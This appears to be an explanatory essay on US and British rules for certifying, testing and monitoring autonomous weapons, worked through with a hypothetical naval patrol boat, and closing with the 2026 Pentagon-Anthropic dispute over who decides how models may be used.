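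A semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption if it also has a mode designed to let it select targets itself. The navy therefore could not avoid the review by promising to leave that mode off. Patriot's automatic mode shows why this rule is sensible. According to Hawley, the officer who ordered launchers to "ready" was not thinking about what that mode would do.

Leaving out unarmed platforms makes the rules simpler, but a system that picks targets could then go unreviewed. Suppose the navy connects the unarmed boat to a gun ashore that fires at whatever the boat labels hostile, so that the boat's classifier decides whom the gun shoots. A careful reviewer would treat boat and gun as one weapon, but the boat's owner might not think to ask for a review. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.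 Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver lifts only the senior review, so the duty to test and the law of war still apply. Congress has since added a requirement to report waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the requirement as enacted in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

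The directive does not require a human in the loop for every shot. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". A commander might meet the standard by deciding where and when to switch on the weapon and what kinds of target it may attack. The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright, and relies on reviewers to reject the bad ones.

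### How the Pentagon tests AI in service conditions

In operational testing, ordinary users operate a system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to do this for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or unarmed, so it would cover an American version of the patrol boat.

The manual requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see. Suppose the boat's contractor builds 50 versions of the classifier, each right 90% of the time, and tests them all on the same 200 images. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 94 or 95% by luck. The contractor can honestly report that score, but the version will still be right only 90% of the time on new images. The withheld data must also include unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs, because a classifier may do well only on pictures like those it learned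 from.

Testers also have to assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The manual tells testers to help write the purchase contract so that it gives them access to the developer's training data, models and methods. Without this clause, a navy may be unable to find out what data its boat's classifier was trained on.

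The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. The directive still requires armed systems that use these methods to be tested, but testers have no official procedure for some of the most capable software. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, which could fill part of the gap.

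### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also requires their AI to have four properties:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The patrol boat detects craft as promised in daylight and calm water.
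- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. The boat still detects most craft when the waves exceed the certified one metre.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Engineers can make the boat put guarding the entrance ahead of chasing yachts.
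- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The officer can see that the boat has left its post and recall it.

These definitions describe what a certifier should look for but do not set a required level. Controllability is also a weaker standard than the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, whose operator must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. For example, an officer who recalls an armed boat after it has fired on a fishing crew has taken corrective action, but too late to prevent the harm. Steerability may be the hardest to demonstrate, because engineers can read the priorities in a hand-written planner but have to infer those of a learned planner from its behaviour.

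The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House presents this as protection for troops who depend on the system. It would also help certifiers, because if a contractor updated the boat's classifier without telling the navy, the navy would not know that its test results were out of date.

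Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have released an updated version by early December, so the 2023 text, which came just over ten years after the original, remains the latest public one.

Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI were due within 120 days, by 3 October. The order required the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit them to White House officials for review. It calls for publication only "where appropriate", and some of the methods may be classified, so officials could have met the deadline without publishing anything.

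Congress may also act. A Senate committee approved its own rules in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2027 defence bill had still not become law by early December.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's rules, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, apply to AI in general, whereas the American directive applies to weapons. The British rules would therefore cover the unarmed patrol boat's classifier, and they make a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for its use of AI. This closes the gap seen in the case of the boat and the gun ashore. The drawback is that the same rules have to suit both a targeting system and office software, so a lot depends on how well staff match scrutiny to risk. British policy on weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which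 is about as flexible as the American wording.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, though the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Until then, a navy's lawyers must review an armed boat under the existing law of war.

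### Licensing one task at a time

Under task-based certification, a machine earns approval in steps, much as a student pilot first flies with an instructor, then alone in easy conditions, and later at night or from a ship. For the patrol boat, the steps might be:

| Stage | What the boat may do | What it needs for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Patrol the north entrance by day while the crew keeps a full watch and acts only on what it sees itself | Sixty days of patrols, with an explanation for every craft that the crew saw and the boat missed |
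| Supervised | Report to the officer, while a second watcher checks the north entrance | Evidence that officers catch enough of the boat's wrong calls on busy watches |
| Qualified by day | Watch the north entrance alone, within the certified conditions | A separate set of trials in the dark |
| Qualified by night | Do the same after dark | Trials among ferries, and proof that the boat keeps out of their channel |
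| Qualified for the south | Take over the south entrance when the crew is busy elsewhere | No further stage |

The learner stage exposes the boat to situations no tester would have thought to set up, such as a regatta or a drifting mooring buoy. It provides very little evidence about how the boat handles intruders, because hardly any real traffic is hostile, so the navy must keep sending practice intruders.

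A good daytime record predicts night performance less reliably for the boat than for a pilot, because the boat switches from its daylight camera to its thermal camera after dark. If engineers trained the classifier on separate images from each camera, success with one shows little about how it will perform with the other. Each stage of approval therefore requires new evidence, and the boat may never qualify for some stages.

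There must also be rules for withdrawing a certificate. Suppose the certificate requires the boat to miss no more than 5% of approaching craft, and the boat missed about 3% in trials. Every three months the navy tests it with 100 practice craft and suspends the certificate if it misses eight or more. A boat that still misses 3% has about a 1% chance of failing each check, and a 4% chance of failing at least one in a year. If the boat deteriorates and misses 12%, it has a 92% chance of failing each check. If it misses 8%, the chance is only 55%, so small declines can go unnoticed for months.

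The watch officer should be able to suspend the boat's approval at once without proving anything, but only the certifier can restore it. Restoring it by mistake could leave the entrance open, which is worse than the tiring night a needless suspension would give the crew. Suspensions can also remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. The restrictions placed on Patriot after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003 were still in force in similar form 14 years later. Each suspension should therefore have a review date, and the certifier can often move the boat back one stage instead of returning it to harbour.

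### Why approval has to expire

A certificate rests on evidence about a particular boat, crew, harbour and opponent, and all of them change. The directive requires a modified weapon to go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures its users expect from an enemy differ substantially from what the officials approved.

The last kind of change can happen even if nobody modifies the boat. An opponent may buy a better jammer or start using fishing boats as cover. Ukraine's falling interception rate in 2025 showed how quickly such changes can make a good result obsolete. The directive therefore also requires the weapon's owner to watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing.

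The word "substantially" allows performance to decline gradually. Suppose the boat detects 97% of craft when the navy certifies it, and each monthly update lowers this by 0.4 percentage points. Testers who compare each version with the previous one would need thousands of approaches to notice the drop. After 12 updates the boat detects only 92.2%, below the promised 95%, though no single update made a substantial difference. Testers should therefore compare every version with the version the navy certified.

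Richard and colleagues want approvals to carry conditions under which they expire, and to name an owner for each risk that remains. On the patrol boat's certificate, the conditions might be:

- Engineers retrain the classifier or replace a camera. The boat returns to the supervised stage until it has repeated its detection trials.
- The navy redesigns the officer's screen, or more than half the officers who took part in the trials have left. The navy repeats the trials with officers, but not those at sea.
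- Intelligence staff report a new kind of jammer or disguise. The red team tries it within 30 days, and a second watcher covers the north entrance in the meantime.
- The ferry company changes its routes. The boat loses its permission for the south entrance only.
- Twelve months pass. Someone reviews the whole certificate, because the changes that nobody reported are the ones most likely to cause trouble.

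Matching the retest to the change keeps testing costs down. It also eases a conflict in the directive, which calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly but also for tests after every change. The department requires those tests to confirm that an update has not weakened critical safety features, and to use automated tools wherever feasible. Engineers could check the boat's ferry-channel limits in a simulator overnight and install an urgent repair in the morning. The boat would then work under supervision until it had completed the longer trials.

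Whoever owns a risk must be able to do something about it. The navy's tests did not establish what happens if a second craft arrives while the boat is inspecting the first. The harbour commander could own that risk, because the commander can order someone ashore to cover the gap, but the contractor's project manager could not, because the manager has no authority over the watch. When the commander moves to another post, the successor has to accept the risk in writing, or within a few years nobody will own it.

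### What monitoring has to record

The Department of Defense requires each AI-enabled system to have a monitoring plan and criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Testers have to document unexpected outcomes and detect "data drift", a change in the inputs that means the earlier test data no longer represent them. They also have to support ways of raising an alarm, disengaging the system or returning it to an earlier version.

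For each incident, the patrol boat's record should include the software version, the weather, the state of the radio link, and the sensor data from the minutes before. It should also include what the officer saw on the screen and did next. Without the last two, an investigator could not tell a faulty classifier from a confusing display. The record should also include times when the monitor took over or the officer overruled the boat, even if no harm followed, because they are far more common than accidents and may be early signs of one.

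The navy also has to record uneventful watches, because six missed craft in a month would be alarming if 60 approached but reassuring if 2,000 did. The boat's own log will always overstate its performance, however, since it omits any craft the boat never detected. The navy can correct for this by using the practice intruders and by comparing the boat's log with a shore radar's on a few randomly chosen days.

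Someone with the power to act then has to read the record. Sailors on the Gettysburg had noticed the ship's identification faults long before it fired on a friendly jet, but the people on watch did not know about them. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", from detection to recovery, but none of the orders in its public text uses the term. Unless the classified annex contains such an order, each service has to decide for itself who receives the reports and how soon.

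### Speed against assurance

*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that the memorandum shifted American policy's priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Other decisions reflect the same shift. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes an attempt to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for weapons that shoot down drones. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials want it to have some of the powers of an armed service, including authority to acquire equipment. The directive assigns weapons testing and operator training to the existing services, the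 special operations command and the defence agencies, so someone must clarify whether the new command takes on those duties along with the powers.

The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its independent oversight. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Operational testing did not end, because the services' own test agencies run most trials. But under the directive, collecting data after a weapon's first operational tests and retesting it when its behaviour changes are done "as directed by" that office. With half the staff, the office can scrutinise fewer systems as their number grows, and the work after fielding is the easiest to postpone.

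Accidents in 2025 are a good argument for testing autonomous boats as whole systems before fielding them. In August, Reuters reported that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California, and that another had run into its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Tests of each part alone could easily have missed the communication problem. The accidents are a poor argument against testing quickly, since the trials exposed the faults before the boats entered service.

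People who want faster approval can reply that sailors may also die because of delay. Suppose one explosive boat attacks the anchorage each month, and each one that gets through kills five sailors on average. If an armed patrol boat would cut the share that gets through from 40% to 10%, it would save an average of 1.5 lives a month. Three more months of tests would then mean 4.5 more deaths. If there is a 10% chance that the patrol boat has a dangerous flaw, and a 60% chance that the tests would find it, they have a 6% chance of preventing the harm it would do. The tests would save more lives than the delay loses only if the flaw would kill more than 75 people (4.5 divided by 0.06).

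In peacetime the answer changes. If an attack comes once in five years, the same delay results in an expected 0.075 deaths, and the tests are worthwhile if the flaw would kill two people. A fixed testing period will therefore be too long in some situations and too short in others, which is a reasonable argument for having a waiver.

But the calculation depends on figures that only testing can supply. Without testing, a contractor might put the chance of a flaw at 1% and the boat's benefit at twice its actual value. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, though a commander may be willing to accept a risk to sailors that it would be wrong to impose on passing fishermen. The navy rarely has to choose between full use and none. It could send the boat out in the supervised stage, with its weapon locked until an officer approves each shot, and finish the tests while the boat is already doing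 some good.

### Who judges whether a model is fit

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disputed who should decide what a model may be used for. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented.

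The government has a strong claim to the final decision. Its officials answer to elected leaders and know the mission, and a commander cannot depend on a system that a supplier might switch off during a battle. NSPM-11 favors the government. It denies companies the power to disable military AI and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with limited exceptions of up to a year.

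A developer may know more than anyone else about where its model fails. The Pentagon knows least about models like Claude, because its manual on operational testing excludes generative AI. A rule that allows any lawful use does not make up for this, because a weapon can be lawful but unfit, such as a patrol boat that loses track of small craft in heavy rain. Under the directive, the legal review is only one of seven things officials must verify before fielding a weapon.

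Some of a developer's objections are about performance, such as a complaint that its model misidentifies targets too often. A certifier can treat these like any other reason to doubt an assurance case and ask for evidence that answers them. Other objections are moral, such as a belief that no machine should choose whom to kill. Tests cannot settle these, so they have to be dealt with in contracts, legislation or treaties.

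The directive gives developers no vote in the senior review, but the signatories could still require the developer to state in writing which uses it considers its model unreliable for. If the signatories then approved one of those uses, the certificate could name them as responsible for that risk.
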